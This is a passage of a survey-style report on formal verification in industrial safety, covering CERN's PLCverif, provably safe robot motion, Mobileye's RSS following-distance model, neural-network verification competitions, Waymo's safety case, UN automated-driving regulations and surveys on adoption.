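*PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes the tool of the same name that CERN developed. The tool translates a PLC program into a mathematical model automatically, so engineers don't have to build one by hand. Engineers state requirements by filling in the blanks in a fixed English sentence or by adding a special comment to the code. For a robot cell, a requirement might be that at the end of every cycle, the motors are off if the gate is open. PLCverif removes the parts of the model that can't affect the requirement, passes the rest to an existing model checker and reports any counterexample.

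CERN used the tool on the personnel protection system of the Super Proton Synchrotron, an accelerator with 16 access zones. Each zone's PLC runs the same program, with different settings for the zone's doors and emergency handles. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, by Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, gives details of two modules.

The first module decides whether a zone is safe. Its settings and inputs have about 5 × 10^555 possible combinations, too many to test. PLCverif proved the requirement for all of them in 41 seconds because the model checker works symbolically.

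The second module controls the switch between running the beam and letting people in. PLCverif found several discrepancies in it. In one case, the program was right and the formula in the design document was missing a variable. In another, the program's rule for releasing an access key omitted some of the required conditions. The engineers fixed this bug before the system went into service.

These were only a few critical functions. The design document contained 106 formulas for 29 modules, and some other functions had so many inputs and settings that the team ran into state explosion.

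CERN later verified a complete, safety-critical PLC program for the access system of a new accelerator at GSI, a German research centre. GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another verified it. The teams corrected the discrepancies they found until the program matched its formal requirements. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), who describe the project in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, believe this was the first time one organisation had trusted another to verify such a program in real use.

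The program used ready-made Siemens functions whose code is secret. One of them raises an error if a feedback signal doesn't take the expected value in time. To include it in the proof, the verification team read the documentation, ran the function in a simulator, recorded its outputs and wrote about 100 lines of replacement code. They used PLCverif to show that the replacement behaved the same way in every recorded scenario. The real function could still behave differently in a scenario nobody simulated, so the proof of the complete program rests partly on testing.

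Incomplete requirements were the most common problem across CERN's verification projects. Often two rules controlled the same output and nobody had decided which took priority. In a robot cell, for example, the operator might press start in the same cycle as the gate opens, so one rule enables the motors and another disables them.

By the definitions used here, CERN's work counts as production use. Its engineers verify programs that protect people, and the GSI project came several years after the tool's first internal release in 2019. But the safety programs of particle accelerators are unusually well suited to proof. They are far too configurable to test fully, a failure could expose someone to radiation, and a permanent team at CERN maintains the tool.

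An ordinary robot firm would find PLCverif harder to use. In 2022 it supported only 55% of the instructions in one Siemens language for the newer controllers and 25% in another, although the supported instructions included most of those CERN needed. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which proposes a successor, criticises PLCverif for relying mainly on bounded proofs and for running into state explosion when programs contain timers or counters. Robot cells often need timers, for example to check that an arm has stopped within 0.3 s. The criticism comes from a competitor, but it fits PSA's experience with timers in cruise control.

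### Searching for hazards that involve people

A correct safety program can still fail to protect someone if its designers overlooked a hazard. Engineers usually look for hazards by working through a list of prompts and using their judgement. A formal method can automate part of this search.

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) names SAFER-HRC as the main formal approach for industrial work shared by people and robots. In SAFER-HRC, engineers describe the robot, the person, the workspace and the task in a logical language called TRIO, and a solver called Zot checks whether this description allows a dangerous situation, such as a hand between the gripper and the table while the arm is moving. If it does, the engineers can add a protective measure and check again.

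Modelling human behaviour is the difficult part. If workers in the model can enter the cell only through the gate, the solver will never check what happens when someone crawls under the conveyor belt to pick up a dropped screw. If the model allows people to do anything, almost every cell looks dangerous, and the engineers have to sort through warnings about behaviour that will never occur. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) makes the same basic point, that formal safety analysis helps only if its model of human behaviour is reasonably realistic.

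Judging by the public record, SAFER-HRC is a trial technique. There is no clear evidence that any manufacturer uses it on the robot cells it sells. A useful test would compare the hazards it finds with those that experienced safety engineers find in the same cells.

### A verified stop before every movement

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed a way for a robot to check its movements while it works. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) describes a version for robots that learn their movements by trial and error. In each control cycle, the software does the following:

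1. It takes the next short piece of the movement the robot wants to make and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a complete stop.
2. It calculates every place the robot could occupy until it has stopped, and every place a person could reach in that time.
3. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot makes the movement. If they do, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that it verified in the previous cycle.

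The proof works by induction, like the proof that the steering-fluid counter stays in range. The robot starts at a standstill, which is safe. It makes a new movement only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards, so it always has one. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its movements.

Later work also allows gentle contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, which lets the robot touch a person if its kinetic energy is below an injury limit. The limit depends on whether the robot could trap the person against something. For a sharp edge touching a hand, it is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if the hand is trapped.

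The team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, inside the robot's workspace. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would have completed under different safety methods. These are some of the results for a blunt tool:

| Method | Movement completed | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | yes |
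| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | yes |

The fixed zone did badly because people were working inside it most of the time. In an ordinary cell, where people come close only occasionally, the gap would be smaller. On a real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the movement, compared with 55.9% for the method that stops before contact, so the simulation seems to have been a fair guide.

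The second row shows that following a common safety rule doesn't always prove that a robot is safe. The final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe in its reduced-speed mode. According to Thumm and colleagues, a heavy robot can exceed the contact limits even at that speed, and a sharp tool can injure someone.

The team also measured collision forces with an instrument that imitates different parts of the body, and none exceeded its limit. These tests were needed because the proof depends on a physical model of the robot and on injury limits from experiments. For some sharp tools, the limits are based on the assumption that human skin behaves like the skin of an animal's dewclaw.

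All of this is trial use. The experiments relied on a motion-tracking system to locate the person, and a factory would need a sensor with equally reliable limits on its error and delay. Thumm and colleagues call their method certifiable, which is a claim that a certifier could accept it, not that one has.

An earlier project had a clearer route to industry. *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*, by Althoff, Giusti and colleagues, describes robot arms built from interchangeable modules that can program themselves and verify their own safety after reassembly. In a user study, this approach reduced the robot's idle time by 36% compared with current safety standards. A TUM press release (2019) reported this as a 36% reduction in the time needed to complete tasks, which is a larger improvement if the robot was idle for only part of the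 task. RobCo, a startup from Althoff's group, has adopted the self-programming idea, but this doesn't establish that its customers' robots use the safety proofs.

### Faster robots need more complicated safety systems

Separate safety controllers were originally appealing because they could stay simple. Methods that let a robot keep working near people tend to make these controllers more complex. SARA shield, for example, needs a model of the arm, the position of each part of the person's body and a calculation in every control cycle. A manufacturer would have to show both that the method is sound and that the code implements it correctly.

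Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, tries to close this gap for a simpler monitor, which assesses risk from its observations and selects an action. Rashid wrote both the executable program and its proofs in Lean. The proofs show, among other things, that the monitor never lets the robot continue when the policy calls for intervention and that it intervenes no more than necessary. They assume correct observations, so a person the sensor misses is still at risk.

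Another approach puts the separation rule inside the motion controller. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a function to calculate how much safe distance would remain if the robot braked now, and restricts the robot's movements to keep that distance large enough. The robot can then slow down smoothly or turn away before a separate controller has to stop it. But if a firm relied on this function alone, the motion controller would become safety-critical again.

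Better sensors create a similar problem. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed thermal cameras that distinguish people from delivery vehicles, so that a robot doesn't have to slow down for a vehicle. A laser scanner that stops the robot for every object is inefficient, but it can't mistake a worker for a vehicle. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate parts of the body and reduced the time for a job by up to 15%, but they say their system is not certified or ready for deployment.

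### Autonomous robots and ROS

Robots that choose their own actions are harder to verify than a robot arm in a work cell. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues surveyed the research and judged that testing and simulation alone can't ensure that such robots are correct or provide enough evidence to certify them.

The survey found a wide range of formal techniques, with model checking and temporal logic appearing often. Few of the examples come from factories; they include football-playing robots, a home assistant in a test house, underwater vehicles and swarms that search for objects. The survey shows that researchers can apply formal methods to many kinds of robot, but it offers little evidence that manufacturers do. Many of these robots also fall outside ISO 10218, which excludes medical, underwater, domestic and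 public service robots, so their makers can't simply adopt its separation rule.

Developers often build such robots on the ROS framework. ROS components exchange messages, so a proof about one component usually has to assume something about the messages it receives from others. Suppose engineers prove that a component never passes on a speed command above 0.25 m/s. If someone later adds a joystick component that sends commands straight to the motors, the robot can exceed that limit even though the proof about the first component is still valid.

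One project in the survey used logic on a ROS robot to predict a human teammate's plans. This helps the robot choose actions but doesn't prove that its software is correct. The more recent US Army project ran ROS 2 on the seL4 kernel, but the kernel can't check whether a speed command is sensible.

A run-time monitor could help here too, because it can check each command just before it reaches the motors. The survey includes a tool that generated monitors for an autonomous rover from formal descriptions. Using a monitor requires much less knowledge of the other components than proving that the whole robot is safe, but engineers still have to make sure that no command can bypass the monitor.

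Robot developers rely mostly on testing, simulation and, according to the 2020 survey of service-robot developers, their team's experience. Rashid reports that even the monitors that protect people are typically conventional software, which developers check mainly through testing and simulation. Simulation lets developers try dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but it covers only the situations they generate, and its results are only as accurate as the simulator.

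### Unused or unpublished?

There is little public evidence that robot makers use formal verification in production. The clearest cases of formal verification on safety PLCs come from CERN and GSI, which don't make robots. The companies that use Dezyne build other kinds of machines.

Formal verification is probably rare for the safety programs of individual robot cells. Fernández and colleagues reported a successful project, but wrote that several obstacles remained before model checking could become common practice in industrial automation. They thought the most important were slow verification and the lack of integration with the tools that PLC programmers already use. The machinery standards also give firms little reason to overcome these obstacles, because their requirements never reach the level at which formal proof is highly recommended.

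Another reason may be that the safety controller is simple. A program with ten on/off inputs and no memory has only 1,024 possible cases, so an engineer can test them all and get the same assurance as a proof. Formal verification is much more useful when the program has timers, many settings or several zones that depend on each other, as at CERN.

Much less is known about the software that manufacturers build into safety PLCs and robot arms. CERN's engineers had to reconstruct the behaviour of Siemens's functions from documentation and simulations, so they were unlikely to know whether Siemens had proved them correct. A manufacturer can sell a certified controller without publishing how it checked the code, while university researchers need publications and CERN shares its tool openly. The lack of papers about built-in software is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers don't use formal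 verification.

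## Safety proofs for automated driving

Engineers can prove useful properties of an automated car, but not that it drives safely. The car can encounter anyone on a public road, whereas the designers of a gated robot cell know roughly who will enter it. Much of the software that interprets the car's surroundings was also trained on examples.

### Why a driving system has no complete specification

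Perception is part of the difficulty because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) lists the lack of such precise definitions among the main challenges for formal verification.

No car can satisfy the requirement "never be in a collision", even though its precision makes decisions about where to drive look easier to specify. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars. Any of them could swerve into it, and it would have nowhere to go. A car can be sure of avoiding this situation only by staying off the road.

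"Never cause a collision" is more realistic, but someone has to define what counts as causing one. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and courts decide what that means case by case.

Engineers therefore prove narrower claims. They can show that a car keeps enough distance to stop, that a planned manoeuvre avoids every place other road users could legally be, or that a network's output stays the same when an image changes slightly.

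### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors work at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the duty of care mathematically. It starts from five common-sense rules. The first is not to hit anyone from behind, and others include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

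Suppose a car follows another at speed v_r, and the car in front drives at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car needs a time ρ to react and may still be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. The safe distance is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)
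```

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here is the calculation for two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s²:

```
rear car, reacting:   30 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5²  =  15.4 m
rear car, braking:    31.5² / (2 × 4)          = 124.0 m
front car, braking:   30² / (2 × 8)            =  56.3 m
safe distance:        15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3      ≈  83 m
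```

The common two-second rule would give only 60 m.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. It assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is therefore slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. This means the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula covers the second case.

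The rest of the proof is by induction. As soon as the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may take time ρ to react, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap is still just large enough when the response begins, so the response prevents a collision. The car is then back in a safe situation, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

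*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of this proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper also translates the proved model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and tests the code in simulation.

The proof doesn't depend on how the car normally chooses its movements. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex system drives until the RSS condition fails. A simple controller then carries out the proper response, and the complex system takes over again once there is some safety margin. The safety controller in a robot cell has a similar role.

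### What the proof assumes

The answer of 83 m is only as good as the numbers behind it. The table changes one number at a time:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 83 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 139 m |
| Rear car can brake at 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 207 m |

If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. A higher b_max makes this less likely, but it makes the rear car leave gaps so large that it obstructs traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values like b_max, because these values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

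RSS also assumes accurate measurements of the distance and both speeds, so the formula can't help if the sensors miss the car in front. Mobileye addresses this with a separate statistical argument, which relies on at least two independent systems to detect each object. Suppose each system makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 100,000. If the errors are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and engineers can measure the two error rates separately with a feasible amount of data. But heavy rain may affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and the combined failure rate could then be much higher.

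### Criticisms of RSS

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the formula in detail. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the research and employed Weast, so the team had little reason to exaggerate the problems it found.

The formula can give too short a distance when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a truck that can brake at only 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The car needs about 77 m to stop and the truck 112.5 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car is still accelerating when the truck begins to brake, and it would hit the truck long before either stopped. It needs a gap of about 2.4 m. The original proof is still valid, because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but an engineer who used the formula without checking that assumption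 would get a wrong answer. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

The larger problem is that nobody knows exactly how hard a car can brake. It depends on tyres, brake wear, slope and the road surface, and a car in a bend needs some of its grip for steering. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip, for example if the front car brakes on a cleared track and the one behind slides on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated that the safe distance at 25 m/s was about 40 m when both cars had good brakes and grip, but 727 m when the rear car was on ice and the front car had excellent grip. A car that always kept a 727 m gap would be impractical in summer.

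One proposal is to divide driving conditions into small sets, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and prove a safe distance for each. The car then switches between sets as conditions change. This makes the distances practical, but the guarantee depends on the car choosing the right set. A bridge may be icy when the road leading to it is dry, so the car would have to become cautious before it detected any ice.

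*VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that values fixed at design time are either unsafe or too cautious once conditions change. It proposes using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to help adapt the safety limits to the surroundings. This could make the car more practical, but a learned system would then supply assumptions for the proof. If that system misclassified ice as a wet road, the guarantee would no longer hold.

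RSS can also assign blame in questionable ways. It holds a driver responsible for a collision if that driver didn't make the proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that departing from the proper response may benefit other road users. For example, a driver might brake more gently than RSS requires so that a truck behind has more time to stop.

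### RSS in standards and products

The assumptions behind RSS have spread further than the formula. The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may reasonably behave, according to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. An IEEE white paper (2023) explains how several formal safety models use such assumptions, so a firm can follow the standard without adopting RSS.

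Weast chaired the standard's working group for more than two years. He stepped down in 2022, and Francesca Favarò of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, took over as acting chair (IEEE, 2022). The group is still active, and an amendment in May 2026 added more scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and NVIDIA, but not Mobileye. The group has also published a guide to applying the standard, in which it warns that following the standard doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

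There is less public evidence about products. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye used RSS in its test fleet, and Mobileye's *AV Safety* still lists it among the company's technologies. *Tech stack*, a set of unofficial notes, places RSS in SuperVision, a hands-off driving system in production cars from Zeekr. If that is right, RSS is in production use at one supplier. Proving that the car's software implements the formula correctly would still be a separate task.

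### Checking each plan on the road

RSS fixes its rules in advance, while online reachability analysis checks each manoeuvre during the drive, much as some experimental robot arms check their movements. The car carries out a manoeuvre only if it has a fail-safe plan that avoids anywhere other road users could reach in the meantime.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian standing a metre from its lane. The software assumes that the pedestrian could walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. Every half second, it evaluates a plan to drive on for another half second and then brake at 8 m/s². Under this plan, the car would travel 5 m before braking and 6.25 m while braking, and would stop after 1.75 seconds.

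From 15 m away, the car would stop 3.75 m short of the pedestrian's position. The pedestrian can walk at most 3.5 m in that time, so the plan is safe and the car drives on. From 10 m away, the same plan would take the car past the pedestrian's position, so the software rejects it. The car instead brakes immediately, following the plan the software approved half a second earlier, and stops in time.

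But with these assumptions the car could hardly ever pass anyone on a pavement. Koopman and colleagues make a similar point about parked cars. A child could run out from behind any of them, but traffic would never move if every driver assumed that one would.

Researchers usually predict only those movements of other road users that traffic rules allow. *SanDRA* (2025) does this for a car in which a language model suggests manoeuvres. The software goes through the suggestions until it finds one that it can verify as safe. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who illegally steps somewhere the prediction excluded.

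The fail-safe plan also has to end somewhere safe. A robot arm can stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. *SanDRA* suggests switching to a formally verified cruise control, which could follow the traffic indefinitely. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every software component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply a fail-safe plan with it.

Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues published a version for city driving in 2020 and tested it on critical situations recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe movements, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is good evidence that the check works independently of the planner. The recorded road users couldn't react to the car, so the tests couldn't show how people would respond to its braking.

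An earlier project tried online verification of lane changes on a real Cadillac SRX, according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019). All of this is trial use, and there is no clear public evidence that any carmaker uses the technique in production cars. It needs reliable limits on the position and speed of everyone nearby, including people hidden behind a van, and these are hard to get from a car's sensors.

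### Searching simulations for a failure

Engineers who can't prove that a car meets a requirement can look for a case in which it doesn't. Falsification tools automate this search. The engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic, for example "the gap to the car in front is always more than 1 m". The tool then runs simulations and scores each one by how close it came to breaking the requirement. In this example, the score is the smallest gap minus 1 m, so a negative score means a violation.

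Suppose another car cuts in 20 m ahead and then holds its speed. The automated car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s²:

| The other car is slower by | Smallest gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.7 m | 5.7 |
| 12 m/s | 2.0 m | 1.0 |
| 14 m/s | collision | negative |

An ordinary test would report "pass" for the first two runs. But the second run scored much closer to failure, so the tool tries an even slower car and finds the collision. Real searches vary many quantities at once, such as the timing of the cut-in, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

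A search that finds no collisions doesn't prove that the software is safe, because the tool may have missed a dangerous combination. The search can also find collisions that no driver could have avoided, from which engineers learn little about the software. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) addresses this second problem by replaying the other car's movements against a reference driver. The main reference comes from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, and RSS serves as an additional check. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the automated car probably should have avoided it too.

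There is much better evidence that industry uses scenario-based testing, in which engineers build a library of situations and run each new version of the software through it. Waymo does this before it approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out, and compares the results with those of a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. A scenario counts for the software if the software avoids more collisions, or causes less severe injuries, than the model, and against it otherwise. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.

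Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that developers may tune a car to pass known scenarios without making it safer in similar ones. Testing on new scenarios reduces this risk, and Waymo tracks how often it discovers new situations that could cause severe injuries. A falling rate suggests few remain undiscovered, though it may also mean the company is looking in the wrong places.

### Proofs about neural networks

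A neural network is a fixed calculation, so a tool can bound its output for a whole set of inputs, much as abstract interpretation does for ordinary code. Suppose a tiny network reads how far a car is from the centre of its lane, x, and calculates how strongly to slow down:

```
h1 = x   if x is positive,   otherwise 0
h2 = −x  if x is negative,   otherwise 0
y  = h1 + h2
```

The car is at most 1 m from the centre, so x is between −1 and 1. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A simple analysis treats h1 and h2 separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, so the analysis allows y to reach 2 and the proof fails. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, h2 is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, h1 is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both cases satisfy the requirement, so the proof is complete.

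Real networks contain thousands or millions of such units, so the number of possible splits is enormous. The best tools calculate tighter bounds first so they need fewer splits, and they run many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

An annual competition shows how far they have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. These are some of the results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

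| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not stated | 50 | 34 | 16 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and the winner proved every case, though some of those cases changed only a single pixel while others changed the whole image. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and had been simplified by their designers, but the winner still left 77 cases undecided. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, but any false proofs would be hard to detect because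 the α,β-CROWN team, which designed this test, had removed most cases with known violations.

None of the tools proved any of the traffic-sign cases. In most of them, the winning tool found small changes in brightness that altered the network's answer. These networks used heavily simplified arithmetic to save energy, so networks in production cars may do better or worse.

The tools are not fully reliable. The organisers marked one of the winner's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. In the cruise-control test, the winner reported 34 proofs and 16 violations, while two other tools each reported 17 violations in the same 50 cases, so the winner reported a proof in at least one case where each of the others reported a violation. The organisers penalised nobody for this. Rounding is the likely cause, because the rules allow counterexamples that only just miss the limit. Ladner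 and colleagues eventually want tools to output proofs that others can check.

Two researchers had Claude Code write most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. This suggests that building a competitive verifier now takes much less work, which makes it more important to check the results independently.

### Why a robust answer isn't a safe car

Most of the image tests concern local robustness, so each proof covers only one picture and very slightly changed versions of it. In one set of tests, on networks that recognise objects indoors for robots, the winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but the camera movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A car's camera moves much further when the car goes over a bump. Low sun, a dirty lens or a person half hidden behind a van also changes an image far more than these proofs allow.

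Training networks to be robust can make them easier to verify, but it can also reduce their accuracy. One of the best such networks in the competition classified only 84% of ordinary small photographs correctly, and its developers could prove local robustness for 66%.

Safety depends on how the whole car behaves over several seconds, so even a perfect classifier wouldn't be enough to show that the car drives safely. A network that misses a stop sign in one frame may do no harm if it sees the sign in the next, but recognising the sign too late may cause a crash, even if the network does so reliably.

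The results are more useful when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. The aircraft networks receive five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can state which advice is wrong for a given range of those numbers. The inputs in the cruise-control test are similarly clear. For cameras, one of the competition's tests added a second network that generates images of a vehicle at a given distance, and checked whether the estimated distance stayed close to the true one. This is closer to a driving requirement, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

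### What Waymo's safety case relies on

To put driverless cars on the road, a developer has to combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough. Waymo has described its approach in the most detail. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out the overall argument, and a 2025 paper lists twelve criteria for approving a release.

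The criteria include hazard analysis, cybersecurity, scenario tests, obeying traffic rules and not stopping in dangerous places. One criterion requires engineers to attach a measurable check to every requirement and assess the risk of any that fail. Either a formal proof or a test could serve as such a check.

Another criterion compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles with a human benchmark. Mobileye's researchers had argued that such statistics can't establish safety. They estimated that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, or 30 million miles. A car with the same rate would have about a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the software could mean starting the test again.

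Waymo needs fewer miles because it also counts minor collisions and near misses, and simulates how they might have ended. This helps only if near misses are a good guide to fatal crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this holds in rare, difficult situations. They also warn that a simulator may predict the behaviour of one version of the software well but miss a strange new behaviour in the next. Waymo replies that no single method is sufficient, so each release has to satisfy several, and the company later compares its predictions with what happens on the road.

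Favarò and colleagues publish no thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the criteria are. Aurora and Gatik, which develop driverless trucks, have published frameworks for their safety cases, but Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

### What regulators ask for

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One, UN Regulation 185, contains rules for approving vehicles, including cars, buses and trucks. The other is a global technical regulation, which each participating country has to put through its own rule-making process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. National rules may therefore take some time to follow.

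The technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the cars after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts put more weight on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. A manufacturer can include a formal proof in its safety case, but the proof saves little work because the manufacturer must still do all three kinds of test.

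In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA welcomes the rules but describes them as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology. Much will depend on how closely authorities examine manufacturers' safety cases.

Mobileye's route to approval illustrates how small a part proof may play. In March 2026, the testing company TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for highly automated driving (Mobileye, 2026). S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* reports that the audit confirmed conformity with a 2022 EU regulation and assessed how the company governs safety. An auditor can assess safety governance without checking the following-distance proof.

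## What engineers report about adoption

Surveys and interviews can help explain why a company doesn't adopt formal verification more widely after a successful trial, which case studies often leave out. They don't reliably show how many firms use it, because most participants are already interested in it. They are more useful for comparing obstacles to adoption.

### Scania's verdict after eight years

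After six case studies in eight years, Nyberg and colleagues wrote that they had so far "failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale" at Scania. From the trials and their wider experience of the company, they listed 17 obstacles and 8 enablers, meaning things that help. The table includes all 25, but the grouping is not theirs:

| Group | Obstacles | Enablers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | tools lack features; tools are slow or don't scale; requirements are hard to formalise; code is hard to model; software is needlessly complex; architecture is poor; code is old; code is generic, with many settings; products have many variants | restrictions on how code is written; automation; small monitors; a familiar notation for requirements; feedback to users; standard architectures |
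| Organisational | tools need deep understanding; requirements are poor; requirements are missing; people resist new ways of working; standards don't require formal verification | none |
| Economic | manual work takes a long time; firms have to recruit; evidence that the methods are mature and efficient is missing | methods are efficient in some cases; more safety-critical software is coming |

Some factors could go in more than one group. Old code is a technical obstacle, for example, but it matters mainly because rewriting it costs money.

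The list has no organisational enabler, even though engineers and managers at Scania were generally positive about formal verification. They tended to underestimate the effort and skill it needs. About 1,000 engineers worked on the trucks' electrical systems, while the trials relied heavily on students. To hire specialists, the team would have had to convince senior managers, but the trials hadn't shown that the methods were ready for general use, other carmakers weren't visibly adopting them, and ISO 26262 didn't require them.

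Nyberg and colleagues call this a Catch-22. The methods work well only after a company has invested in training and reorganised its development, but the company wants to see them work before it invests. They propose that researchers improve the tools first. Companies would then run pilot projects on new systems and rewrite their old software later. This delays the largest expense, but the plan depends on researchers producing better tools.

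Scania failed to expand its use of formal verification but did not abandon it, since its trials continued and had better results in 2026. Nyberg and colleagues' admission of failure is credible because they ran the earlier trials themselves and wanted the methods to succeed. Some of the obstacles they met may be less serious elsewhere, because Scania puts unusually little emphasis on written requirements.

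### Who took part in the surveys

The surveys mostly ask about "formal methods", a broader term than formal verification that also covers writing precise specifications.

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports on an online questionnaire that ran from August 2017 to March 2019. It covered past and intended use of formal methods and the difficulty of seven obstacles. The 216 responses came mainly from Europe and North America, and half of the respondents had used formal methods as engineers or consultants. The invitations may have reached 20,000 people, which would put the response rate at 1–2%, and people with no interest in the subject probably ignored them.

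For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 experts to answer 30 questions, and 130 responded, including three Turing Award winners. These experts know the methods well, but many have built their careers on them and may be biased in their favor.

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews. They asked about one successful use of verification and one failure, which makes it harder to tell only success stories. Just nine of the 30 worked in industry, and 17 helped to develop tools they used, but 27 of the interviews covered projects at companies or with industrial partners.

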